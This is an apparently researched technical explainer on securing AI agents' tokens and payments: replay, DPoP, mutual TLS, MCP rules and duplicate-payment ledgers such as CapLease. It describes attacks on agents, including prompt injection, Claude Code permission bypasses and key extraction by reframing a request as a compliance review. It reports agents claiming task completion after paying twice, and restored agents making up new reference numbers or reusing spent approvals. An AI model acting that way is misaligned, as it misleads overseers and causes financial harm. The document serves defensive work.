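In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. According to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), which summarises Binance's report of 3 November, the attack began in June, when an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets downloaded a malicious version of a developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and their colleagues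 did. In September they got into a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer to access an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues who worked on the wallets, including the engineer from June.

Binance's account, as Muncaster reports it, does not establish whose permissions the tool used. If it acted only with the interviewed engineer's permissions, the attackers were impersonating that engineer and the tool only made the attack easier. If it had wider permissions of its own, and used them because a request came from an employee's computer, it was a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler. In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) says the attackers used the compromised computer "together with an internal AI tool", which fits either explanation.

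Two later details make excessive permissions more plausible, though they are not conclusive. Muncaster reports that Binance has rebuilt the tool's access controls. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*, the company's co-CEO said on 28 November that Binance had loosened some employee permissions while adopting AI that year. The article does not connect those permissions to the tool.

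One of the two colleagues had a token for deploying software. In the final step, on 29 October, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious program against the service that approved withdrawals. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have carried out every other step without AI. The case shows that attackers will use a company's AI tools when they find them, but it is weak evidence about prompt injection, which none of these accounts mentions.

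### How often does injection succeed?

Invariant Labs, RyotaK, Microsoft and Unit 42 each show that an attack can work, but none of them measures how often it does. Researchers who look for vulnerabilities tend to publish the attempts that succeed, so even a long list of demonstrations cannot show how often attacks succeed. The model in Invariant Labs' test also dates from May 2025, so its failure is weak evidence of how a newer model would do.

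The later findings show that the problem persisted into 2026. By June, RyotaK had reported around 50 vulnerabilities that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system and run their own commands. Many of these may be ordinary software bugs, so the number is not a count of successful prompt injections. Microsoft expected Claude to refuse a direct request for a secret key, but its researchers got the key by describing the task as a compliance review and asking for the key in altered form. A test that used only the direct request would have made the model look safer than it was.

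Any success rate therefore depends on the model and on whether the attacker can try again and see what went wrong the last time. If each of *n* independent attempts has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance will be higher if the attacker learns from failures and lower if they keep repeating a message that the model recognises.

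How many times an attacker can try depends on where the agent works. An outsider can easily open many issues in a public repository and may be able to watch how the agent responds. Someone sending fake invoices to the finance agent gets less information, and a person may notice the repeated attempts. A failure rate that is acceptable for the finance agent could therefore be far too high for the repository agent. The harm from a single success also matters, since a wrong label on an issue is easy to correct but a payment to a stranger may not be.

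### Which token checks still pass

The requests in the GitHub and share-purchase demonstrations would pass every check that a service normally makes on a token, as long as the token covered the action. The right server issued the token, nobody has altered it, it has not expired, and the agent presents it to the service it was meant for. A sender-constrained token would also pass, because the agent has the necessary key and uses it. Okta's list of approved addresses stopped the thief in the Drift case, but it would not help here because the requests come from the agent's usual address.

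The same is true of the attacks on Claude Code's Action until the agent gives a credential away. If the attacker then uses that credential from another computer, a check on the sender's key or address may catch it. The check that failed earlier was on which GitHub accounts could trigger the Action, and it didn't test whether the agent's own token was valid.

These checks pass because they test whether the token permits the request, and in each attack it does. The problem is the reason for the request, which the service does not receive. GitHub receives the same request to read a private repository whether the user or an attacker prompted it. Shorter token lifetimes and stronger signatures do not change this. The service's records are also misleading afterwards, because they attribute the action to the user or to the agent's account. Finding the attacker's text requires the agent's own log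 of what it read.

Among the ordinary checks, only a token's scope can stop part of such an attack, if someone has set it narrowly enough beforehand. If the token had covered only the Pacman repository, the agent could not have read the user's salary from a private repository. It could still have posted whatever the attacker wanted in the Pacman repository under the user's name.

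## Can a token be made useless to a thief?

A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies the finance agent's access token can use it. The accounting service can prevent this by also requiring something the thief cannot copy from a log, such as proof that the sender holds a secret key. The issuer can also make the token expire quickly or limit where it works. Most of these defences are older than AI agents, and the oldest address the simpler problem of telling a new message from a recording of an old one.

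### Telling a new message from an old one

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a way for two computers to agree on a secret key with help from a trusted server.

1. A asks the server for a key to use with B.
2. The server creates a key and sends it to A, along with a sealed copy that only B can open.
3. A forwards the sealed copy to B.
4. B opens it, and uses the key to send A an encrypted random number.
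5. A decrypts the number and sends back an altered version, which shows that A has the key.

*Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981) considers what happens if somebody later discovers one of these keys. A thief who had recorded the third message and then worked out the key inside it could send the recording to B long afterwards. B would open it and test the sender with a random number. The thief would pass, because the test showed that the sender had the key but not how old the key was. *Authentication Revisited* summarises the criticism by saying that the thief could go on impersonating A indefinitely. *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* gives the attack as a classic example of reusing a message from one run of a procedure in another.

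Denning and Sacco had the server put the time inside the sealed copy so that B could reject an old one. This also made the last two steps unnecessary. However, Gavin Lowe published an attack on the new version in 1997, according to a protocol catalogue kept by LSV, a French computer science laboratory. The attacker resends the third message to B while its timestamp is still acceptable, and B concludes that A wants to set up another key. B could prevent this by remembering recently accepted messages or by bringing back the random number.

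Modern defences against replay still combine these three methods. A timestamp requires the two computers' clocks to roughly agree, and leaves a short period in which a copy works. A random value chosen by the receiver, called a nonce, does not depend on clocks but can take an extra exchange of messages. A record of used identifiers catches exact repeats, but every server that might receive the repeat has to share it. Timestamps keep the record manageable, because a server can delete the entries for messages too old to be accepted. None of the three methods helps when a system issues a fresh token for an old approval.

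### How DPoP ties a token to a key

A recent message can still come from a thief. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for making a token work only for the holder of a particular key.

The agent's software first creates a pair of keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone may see. When it asks the authorization server for an access token, it includes a short statement, called a proof, signed with the private key. The server checks the proof and ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key. The fingerprint is a hash, a short value computed from the key so that nobody can feasibly find another key with the same value. The server usually writes the fingerprint into the token, but a service can also look it up.

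After that, the agent's software must make a new proof for every request. These are the main fields.

| Field | Contents | Misuse it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The public key | Signing with some other key |
| `htm` | The request's method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting | Using a proof for reading to make a payment |
| `htu` | The web address of the request, without any search terms | Using the proof at another address |
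| `iat` | The time when the software made the proof | Using an old proof |
| `jti` | A unique identifier, for example 96 random bits | Using a proof twice |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | Using the proof with a different token |
| `nonce` | A value recently supplied by the server, if it supplies them | Preparing proofs in advance |

The proof also specifies its signature algorithm and carries the label `dpop+jwt`, so that nobody can pass off another signed document as a proof.

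Fett and colleagues list twelve checks for the server. The request must contain exactly one properly formed proof with all the required fields, the right label and an acceptable algorithm. The signature must verify with the public key in the proof, and the proof must not include a private key. The method and address in the proof must match the request, any nonce must match the one the server gave out, and the proof's creation time must be recent, preferably within seconds or minutes. The hash in the proof must match the token, and the public key must match the fingerprint tied to the token. The token must also pass its usual checks.

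Fett and colleagues recommend remembering used identifiers, though this is not one of the twelve checks. They say it gives very strong protection against replayed proofs but may be impractical when several servers at one address don't share memory.

Whoever controls the agent's computer can also make proofs dated in the future, copy them to another machine and use them there without the key. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this to get around the bank's audit controls. These proofs are useless if the server requires a nonce that nobody can predict. Without nonces, they work until the access token they were made for expires, so Fett and colleagues advise against long-lived tokens in that case.

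### One theft, five attempts

Suppose the accounting service uses DPoP, and an intruder finds the finance agent's still-valid access token in a server log. The intruder wants to use it to schedule a $4,800 payment to their own account.

1. The intruder sends the token by itself, as if it were a bearer token. The service sees that the token is tied to a key and refuses.
2. The intruder creates a key pair and signs a proof with the right method, address, time and token hash. The signature verifies, but the key does not match the fingerprint, so the service refuses.
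3. The intruder puts the agent's public key in the proof instead. Now the fingerprint matches, but the signature fails, because the intruder does not have the agent's private key.
4. The log also contains the agent's old proofs. The intruder tries one from a request to list invoices, and the service refuses because the method is wrong.
5. The intruder watches the log until the agent schedules a payment, and immediately sends the token with that payment's proof. All twelve checks pass. The service refuses only if it remembers the identifier.

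If the fifth attempt works, the intruder can repeat the agent's payment or attach a genuine proof to a different one. This is possible because the proof covers the method and address of the request, but not its body, which contains the amount and the bank account. Fett and colleagues left out the body deliberately to keep DPoP simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it in transit. They allow developers to add more information to the proof, and a payment service could sensibly add a hash of the body, so that the intruder could at most repeat the original payment.

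The first attempt fails only because the service supports DPoP. A service without DPoP support would probably ignore the fingerprint and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. This makes it easier to introduce DPoP gradually, but it also means a company can have tokens that look protected when they are not.

DPoP can also protect refresh tokens. If the agent's software has no credentials of its own, an authorization server that supports DPoP must tie the agent's refresh token to the same key. The server can do this even if it issues ordinary bearer access tokens, so a company can protect its refresh tokens before the services it uses adopt DPoP. A thief who took both tokens but not the key could use the access token until it expired, but could not renew it.

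### Mutual TLS and single connections

An agent's software can also prove that it has a key through the connection itself. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally requires only the server to identify itself with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent's software also presents a certificate and proves during connection setup that it has the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, uses this to protect tokens. The authorization server ties the token to a hash of the certificate, and the service checks that hash against the certificate on the connection carrying the request. The agent's software can make its own certificate, because the check doesn't depend on who issued it.

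With mutual TLS, the intruder's fifth attempt would fail. The agent proves possession while the connection is being set up, so the log contains no proof to reuse. But mutual TLS is harder to set up. The service must ask for a certificate before it has seen the token, so it must know in advance which requests need one. Asking a web browser for a certificate typically makes it show the user an intrusive menu. When an agent replaces its certificate, its existing access tokens stop working and it must get new ones. Many companies also end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. The load balancer must then pass on the details of the agent's certificate to the service behind it, and Campbell and colleagues do not specify how to do this securely.

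*TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a draft from June 2026, would tie each use of a token to a single TLS connection. It was written mainly for agents that pass work to one another. The two ends of a TLS connection can each compute a value unique to that connection. The agent's software creates a proof by signing this value and a hash of the token with its certificate's private key. The service compares the signed value with its own, so a copied token and proof fail on any other connection. The agent can reuse one proof for as long as the connection lasts, so 500 requests on that connection need only one signature, whereas DPoP would require 500.

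Krishnan and colleagues argue that this is also more secure than DPoP, because a thief who takes a DPoP token and its key can use them from anywhere. But this comparison assumes the thief has the DPoP key and not the certificate's private key. They acknowledge elsewhere that a thief with the certificate's key could make valid proofs too, so the difference in security depends largely on where each key is kept. They point out that DPoP keys are typically kept in the same running program as the agent, so whatever leaks the token may also leak the key. A certificate's key can be kept in a sidecar, a separate program that handles the agent's connections. That is an advantage, although a company using DPoP could keep its key in separate hardware.

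An earlier standard called Token Binding had much the same aim, but the industry did not adopt it. In May 2026, Justin Richer asked on the IETF's OAuth mailing list whether the new draft avoids Token Binding's problems. Krishnan (2026) replied that the draft needs no changes to TLS and creates no permanent identifier for the user's software. The draft's method does not work in browsers or where a load balancer in another location ends the connection. The draft lists one implementation, whose source code is not public.

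### Limiting where a token works

Agents have to show their access tokens to the services they use, and one of those services may be malicious or compromised. If the finance agent's token works at both a currency-conversion tool and the accounting service, the tool's operator can use it to schedule payments. Restricting the token's audience to one service prevents this.

Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, define a way for the agent's software to name the service it wants a token for, so that the authorization server can issue a token for that service alone. They discourage asking for several services at once, because any one of those services could then use the token at the others. Such a token also carries every requested permission at every service. For example, a token with permission to read and to pay at an accounting service and a payroll service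 allows four combinations, when the agent may have needed only two. Where many customers share a service, the name should also identify the customer, so that one customer cannot use a token at another's account.

The authorization server should restrict the token to the service named in the request, but the standard does not strictly require this. *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), an IETF draft intended to fix this, says some servers may ignore the named service and issue an unrestricted token. The standard gives the agent's software no way to confirm which services the token covers.

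Fett and colleagues say that audience restriction has proved too cumbersome for many organisations, and they consider it simpler and more robust to tie tokens to a key. The two methods also protect against different thieves. Audience restriction doesn't stop an intruder from copying the accounting token and using it at the accounting service, but it protects the agent's other services even if the intruder also has the key.

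### Shorter lifetimes and revocation

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works. If a token lasts for a time *L* and is stolen at age *a*, a thief who has no refresh token can use it for *L* − *a*. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the token's life, this averages *L*/2, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute one.

Whether a token's lifetime is short enough depends on how fast the thief works. If a token with lifetime *L* is stolen at a random moment, the probability that it will last at least another *t* is 1 − *t*/*L*. The Drift intruder copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. A thief who needs three minutes has a 95% chance of finishing before a one-hour token expires, and a 40% chance with a five-minute token. So the shorter lifetime would stop more than half of such thefts, if the thief could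 take only one token. It also means that any token in yesterday's log has expired. But an agent that works around the clock has to get 288 tokens a day instead of 24, and it stops within five minutes if the authorization server fails.

This calculation does not apply to a thief who can keep reading the log and take the next token, or to one who has a usable refresh token. One defence against a stolen refresh token is rotation, in which the authorization server replaces the refresh token each time someone uses it. If a thief uses the stolen token first, the agent's copy will fail the next time the agent tries to renew. The failed attempt shows that two parties have had the same token, but not which of them is the thief, so the server should cancel the current token and make the user consent again. If the agent is idle all weekend, the server may not detect the theft until Monday.

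Revocation cancels a token before it expires. OAuth's revocation standard, RFC 7009, lets the agent's software ask the authorization server to revoke a token. However, the accounting service may still accept a revoked token if it checks tokens by itself. Checking each token with a central server avoids this but slows every request. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) consider the delay acceptable in most cases because agents are almost always online.

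A service can check once whether a token has been revoked and reuse the answer for a short time *c*. If someone notices the theft and revokes the token after a time *D*, the thief's access lasts for the token's remaining lifetime, *L* − *a*, or for *D* + *c*, whichever is shorter. With *c* at one minute, a company that notices a theft within five minutes can cut off a one-hour token within six. If the company takes a day to notice, the access token will already have expired, but revoking the refresh token still matters because it may be the only way to stop the thief. Services that act on live risk signals can reduce *D* because they don't have to wait for a person to report the theft.

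### What MCP requires

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes only some of these defences. Authorization is optional in MCP, so the rules below apply only to tool servers that implement it. They come from MCP's authorization specification and its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Measure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Naming the intended tool server when requesting a token | Required |
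| Refusing tokens meant for another server | Required |
| Passing the agent's token on to another service | Forbidden |
| Putting access tokens in the search part of a web address | Forbidden |
| Storing tokens securely | Required |
| Replacing refresh tokens at each use | Required for software without credentials of its own |
| Issuing short-lived access tokens | Recommended |

Suppose the finance agent uses an MCP server to reach the accounting service. The agent's token is only for the MCP server, and the rule against passing tokens on means the server needs a separate token from the accounting service's own authorization server. A thief who copies the agent's token therefore cannot use it directly at the accounting service. The thief could still send it to the MCP server and have it make the request, so the MCP server also needs to protect itself against replay.

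MCP's access-token rules call for a bearer token and do not require the sender to prove possession of a key, but they also direct developers to follow OAuth's general security advice. A company that wants sender-constrained tokens may find mutual TLS easier to add than DPoP, because mutual TLS keeps the usual bearer format, while DPoP replaces the word "Bearer" in the header with "DPoP". IETF's *EPOP* (2026), a draft from July, proposes a single format for key-bound tokens that would work in MCP and in several other systems that do not use ordinary web requests.

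Another MCP rule can make a stolen token more useful to a thief. If an agent needs a permission that its token lacks, its software should request a new token with that permission and all those it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, explains that agents may need more privileges as they discover new information during a long task. Keeping the old permissions saves the user from approving them repeatedly, but it also means that a token stolen late in a task may allow much more than one stolen at the start.

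### How common are these defences?

There appears to be no published measurement of how many services or agents use sender-constrained tokens. *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), by WorkOS, which sells login software, names the social network Bluesky and FAPI 2.0, a security profile that banks use, as adopters. These two examples do not show how common DPoP is elsewhere.

Developers may often leave out even the measures that MCP requires. WorkOS (2026) wrote in September that many developers still don't name the intended server or check the token's audience, although MCP has required naming the server since June 2025. WorkOS gives no figures, but if it is right, a developer who wants to protect an agent would do well to test whether a tool server refuses a token meant for another server, rather than assume that it follows the specification.

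### When the thief gets the key, or doesn't need it

Tying a token to a key helps only if the thief cannot take both. The Drift intruder took tokens from the company's cloud servers and could probably have taken a key stored beside them. An agent that prints all its environment variables will also reveal any private key stored in them.

A company can make the key harder to steal by keeping it where the agent's software can use it but not read it, either in special hardware or in a separate program. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a "credential wallet" that signs on the agent's behalf and never places a key in the model's context. The wallet accepts only requests in a fixed format. It also gives the same message for every refusal, so that an attacker cannot learn its rules by trial and error.

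An intruder who can run code on the agent's machine may not need to read the key. Fett and colleagues note that such an intruder can have the agent's software sign new proofs while the software is online, then use them from another computer. The intruder might also start a new consent procedure that needs no action from the user and tie the resulting tokens to their own key. Someone who steals the identity that a cloud platform assigns to a running program may be able to do the same. Storing the agent's key in hardware still helps, because an intruder who loses access to the machine can no longer sign with that key. However, tokens already tied to the intruder's own key would work until they expired or were revoked.

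An attacker can also defeat DPoP by getting a copied proof to the service before the original, because the service's record of used identifiers blocks only later uses. An attacker who controls a machine that decrypts the agent's traffic on its way to the service can hold back the agent's request and send its proof with a different payment. The service accepts the attacker's request and rejects the agent's as a repeat if it arrives later. Signing the request body would prevent the attacker from changing the payment.

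None of this helps if a prompt injection has misled the agent, because the agent's software then signs the bad request with the genuine key. Adding a hash of the body makes no difference, since the software would sign a body containing a fraudster's account number too. Fett and colleagues discuss a similar problem in browsers, where malicious code on a web page uses a token through the legitimate program. They conclude that keeping the malicious code out is probably the only feasible defence at this level, and leave the problem outside DPoP's scope.

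## Why can one approval be carried out twice?

A company's finance agent may pay the same bill twice even if nobody steals a token and every token is tied to a key, expires within minutes and works only once. Suppose the finance manager has approved a supplier's $4,800 invoice, and the company's authorization server issues single-use tokens for payments.

1. The agent asks for a token. The server confirms that the manager approved the payment and issues one.
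2. The agent presents the token to the accounting service, which pays the supplier and marks the token as used.
3. The service's reply never reaches the agent, which sees only a timeout.
4. The agent cannot tell whether the payment failed or only the reply did, so it asks the server for a token again.
5. The server confirms, correctly, that the manager approved this payment, and issues a second token.
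6. The accounting service has never seen the second token, so it accepts it and pays another $4,800.

The service would have refused the first token if the agent had resent it. Instead, the agent reused the manager's approval with a second token, which is the semantic replay that *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* describes. This can also happen when an agent revises its plan, hands a task to another agent, runs several copies of itself at once, or restarts after a crash.

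### What counts as one approval

To prevent this, the server has to count uses of the approval, however many tokens it issues. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues define an authorization as a combination of three things:

α = (σ, e_u, b)

- σ is the action. It covers the user, the operation, all its details and the resource it affects, so here it includes the manager, the amount and the supplier's bank account.
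- e_u is the confirmation event, the particular occasion on which the manager said yes.
- b is the budget, the number of times the action may happen. Here it is one.

The confirmation event distinguishes a repeat from a new decision. If the manager approves another $4,800 payment to the same supplier next month, σ may be the same but e_u is different, so the agent may pay again. The definition leaves out the session and the program that carries out the payment. These can limit where an approval works, but restarting in a new session does not give the agent a new approval.

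Xu and colleagues then set three limits. The server must not issue more than b chances to act, the system must not admit more than b of them for execution, and the action must not take effect more than b times:

N_issue ≤ b, N_admit ≤ b, N_effect ≤ b

In the example, all three counts reached two, but they can also differ. Two copies of the agent might both check one token before either has marked it as used, and both go ahead. Or a program might start a payment once, crash before recording the result, and pay again when it restarts.

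### From Issued to Committed

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, enforces these limits with a ledger, a database that records what has happened to each approval. Another program first decides whether the action is allowed. CapLease then takes the payment through three states.

1. **Issued.** The server works out σ from the tool's definition and the full details of the payment. It checks that the manager's confirmation covers that action and budget, and creates a record. The ledger permits only one record for each pair of σ and e_u. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record back and no extra payment.
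2. **Prepared.** Just before the payment, the ledger checks that the record is still in the Issued state and changes it to Prepared. It does both in one indivisible step, so if two copies of the agent try at once, only one succeeds. The ledger also computes a key for the payment by hashing the record's number, the tool's name and a slot number. An approval for five payments would have five slots, each with its own key.
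3. **Committed.** The agent's software sends the payment to the accounting service along with the key. The service returns a receipt containing the same key, and the ledger checks the receipt and marks the payment as Committed.

The manager can cancel the payment while it is Issued, but not once it is Prepared, because the request may already be on its way.

If the software crashes between preparing the payment and recording the receipt, it finds the record in the Prepared state when it restarts. The supplier may or may not have the money, so the software sends the request again with the same key. If the accounting service has already paid, it recognises the key and returns the original receipt. If it never got the first request, it pays now.

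Retrying with the same idempotency key works only if the service treats a repeated key as the same request. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but sending $4,800 is not. The key makes the payment idempotent because the service stores the key and the result. At the payment company Stripe, for example, a repeated key with the same details returns the original charge, while one with different details produces an error (Li, 2026, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*).

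The proof that CapLease keeps within the budget follows the three states. The ledger holds one record per approval, with at most b slots, so N_issue ≤ b. Each slot can move from Issued to Prepared only once, so N_admit ≤ N_issue. Every retry for a slot carries the same key, and the service acts on a key only once, so N_effect ≤ N_admit. Together:

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b

If the receiving service ignores the key, the limits on issuing and admitting still hold, but the agent may pay twice after a crash. The proof also assumes that nobody can restore the ledger to an earlier state, that one click by the manager always produces the same e_u, and that the server can detect when two requests are for the same action.

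### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to credentials. They paired each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran each combination three times, for 10,152 runs in total. The agents made an equivalent request again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

| What happened after the first request | Runs with an equivalent repeat |
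|---|---|
| The acknowledgement got lost | 58.0% |
| The request timed out | 46.0% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24.0% |

The rate for each model family was between 36% and 44%. With ordinary single-use tokens, the server rejected the old token every time and issued a new one for every repeat request.

The overall figure is an average over four deliberately awkward situations, so it is weak evidence of how often agents repeat requests in everyday use. Repeating a request can also be correct, such as when a payment timed out because the first request never arrived.

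Li tested nine models available in September 2026 on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and counted completed duplicates instead of requests. When a payment or other action succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. Before trying again, they usually checked what had happened. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of runs.

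These results are partly due to a sentence in the instructions that told the agents to do everything exactly once. When Li removed it for six of the models, the duplicate rate in failures that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22%, mostly because of the weaker models.

### Why checking first is not enough

An agent that checks before paying again can still pay twice if its first request is delayed. The finance agent gets a timeout, looks at the list of payments, finds nothing and sends the payment again. Then the original request arrives. In Li's tests, the same six strong models duplicated the action in 56% of such cases. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

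Li proves that better reasoning cannot solve the problem of slow requests. Until a delayed payment request arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost. To get the bill paid when a request is lost, the agent must eventually send the payment again. It will then do the same when the request is only delayed, and if the delay is long enough, the supplier gets paid twice.

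Waiting helps if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When requests took a fixed 90 seconds to arrive, software that waited two minutes before checking cut duplicates to 1%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that allowed an hour for the request to arrive still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and its average task took about 50 simulated minutes. With idempotency keys, 8% of runs had duplicates and the average task took less than a minute.

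Offering a key for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% across the faults that Li tested. The agents used the keys in 98% of runs without much prompting. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. CapLease avoids both mistakes because the ledger computes the key rather than the model.

Software meant to help the agent can make matters worse. Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout without telling the model. In Li's tests, this reduced the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Another safeguard came with an assurance that it would check before any retry, but the check could not detect a request still in transit. Given that assurance, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help less often, and its rate of duplicates from slow requests rose from 50% to 71%.

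The agent's report is little help in finding the error. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task, so a manager would probably learn of the second $4,800 from the bank statement.

### Which defences stop a second payment?

Xu and colleagues also compared CapLease with four published defences. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard check whether an action is permitted, and SUDP issues a grant for one exact operation. The table gives the share of 282 test cases in which each failure got through.

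| System | Unauthorized first action | Details changed after approval | New token for a used approval | Same token or grant used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with a permission check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
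| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard failed every repetition test because they do not keep track of earlier payments. If they permit a $4,800 payment to the right supplier, they will permit the same payment again. CapLease, used alone, would block the repeat but would let a fraudulent payment through once. A company that wants to stop both repeated and fraudulent payments needs a ledger and a permission check.

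The SUDP row needs a qualification. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which is designed to let an agent have a secret, such as an API key, used on its behalf without holding it. A separate program, the custodian, stores the encrypted secret.

1. The agent proposes an exact operation, such as this payment of $4,800 to this account.
2. The custodian adds a single-use nonce and sends both to the user's own device.
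3. The user reviews the operation and approves it with a passkey, a login key kept on the device. The passkey signs a hash of the operation and the nonce. In the same step it produces the key that the custodian needs to unlock the secret.
4. The custodian checks the signature, uses the secret to carry out the operation, and returns only the result to the agent.

The signed operation includes an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may carry it out. That number would be one for a payment. For a less risky operation, such as reading an inbox, the user can allow unlimited use until the grant expires.

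Each new grant therefore needs a new signature. Xu and colleagues report that a repeat request gets a fresh SUDP grant under the same confirmation, but in the protocol as Yu and colleagues describe it, the manager would have to approve the payment again. The 100% figure fits a company where software signs on the manager's behalf, which SUDP allows, but it is too high for a company where a person signs. Even then, the protocol does not compare new requests with past payments, so a manager who sees the same request twice and has not heard that the first payment went through may well sign again.

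### What the server ledger shows

The server ledger in the last row is a simpler version of CapLease that Xu and colleagues built for comparison. In CapLease, the program making the payment receives a signed document listing the action, the confirmation, the budget and the limits on use. With the server ledger, the program receives only a reference to the record and asks the server to check each step. Both versions keep the same records and use the same states and keys.

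Neither version allowed a duplicate payment. For each of the 282 actions, the researchers requested a new token after the payment, had eight programs try to use one approval at once, presented the same confirmation again, and simulated a crash. They also tried to cancel and prepare each payment at the same time, repeating this 50 times per action. Since the two versions differ only in what the paying program receives, the protection must come from the shared record. Xu and colleagues also draw this conclusion, although it makes their token format look less important.

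A company can therefore keep its existing tokens and add a database table that allows one entry per approval. CapLease's signed document is still convenient when separate programs approve and carry out payments, because each program can read the limits from it.

This approach requires a central record, which has the usual drawbacks of a stateful system. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle for payments. CapLease's three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and the prototype handled 4,650 operations a second. Sharing a ledger between companies is harder, and these tests did not cover it. A company can avoid that problem by keeping the ledger where its own approvals take place, as long as every agent that acts on those approvals has to go through the ledger.

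### When a repeat looks like a new request

The accounting service can ignore a duplicate only if it supports idempotency keys and gets the same key both times. When Xu and colleagues used a service that ignored the keys, duplicates reappeared after crashes. In Li's simulated services, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one, and Li thinks many real services do worse. If the finance agent's bank does not accept keys, the safest response to a missing reply is to stop and have a person ask the bank. When the strongest models had no way to check, they asked the human operator 87% of the time.

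An agent can also defeat the bank's protection by making up a new reference number for the same transfer. Many agent programs save checkpoints so that the agent can go back to an earlier point after an error and try again. Going back restores the agent's memory but does not undo a payment already made. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. In all ten trials with a restoration, the agent made up a new reference number and the bank paid again. In ten trials without a restoration, there were no duplicate payments.

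An ordinary program would probably have sent the same number again, but a language model writes each request from scratch and may word it differently. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by running a receipt service that crashes the agent just after a payment. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to make an agent built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit, pay twice on one approval.

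A restored agent may also find a used token in its memory and treat it as unused. Zheng and colleagues had an agent reuse a manager's single-use approval, given for deleting one customer's data, to delete another customer's. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted it in both trials, while one that kept its own list of used tokens refused it. That list must survive when someone restores the agent, and must not itself be restored to an earlier state. They cite a reported bug in Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, in which a used single-use token became valid again after an administrator restored the database from a snapshot.

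The protocols that companies are designing for agents' purchases do not always require keys either. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a program called Tamarin to search four such protocols for sequences of events that break a security requirement. One requirement was that a single payment should have a single effect. The Agentic Commerce Protocol requires an idempotency key when an agent completes a purchase through its ordinary web interface, but makes the key optional when the agent uses MCP. In a draft for the Machine Payments Protocol, the server adds a purchase to the customer's spending before it replies, so if the reply is lost and the agent retries, the server can count the purchase twice. Developers can close both gaps in the specifications by requiring a key.

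The seller can also go unpaid for some deliveries. In x402, an agent pays for a web resource through a blockchain. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes how the web server, because it keeps no record of its own, may deliver the resource several times for a payment that the blockchain settles only once.

### Different wording and wrong labels

A ledger that allows one record per action works only if the server can match different requests for the same action. The finance agent might first ask to pay "4,800 USD" and then "$4,800.00", or list the details in a different order. If the server treats these as different actions, the agent gets a second record and can pay again. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool that convert equivalent requests to one standard form. They tested the rules on 324 pairs of requests with the same effect and 324 pairs with different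 effects. The rules reduced the share of equivalent pairs treated as different actions from 13.9% to 0.9%, or about three pairs. In the test, the rules never treated two different actions as the same, an error that would have left one of the bills unpaid.

CapLease rejects requests that it cannot interpret with confidence, so the agent needs to know what to do after a refusal. In 100 tasks under attack, agents safely finished 9 when they got a bare refusal, 37 when the refusal included a structured explanation, and 55 when they also used that explanation to replan.

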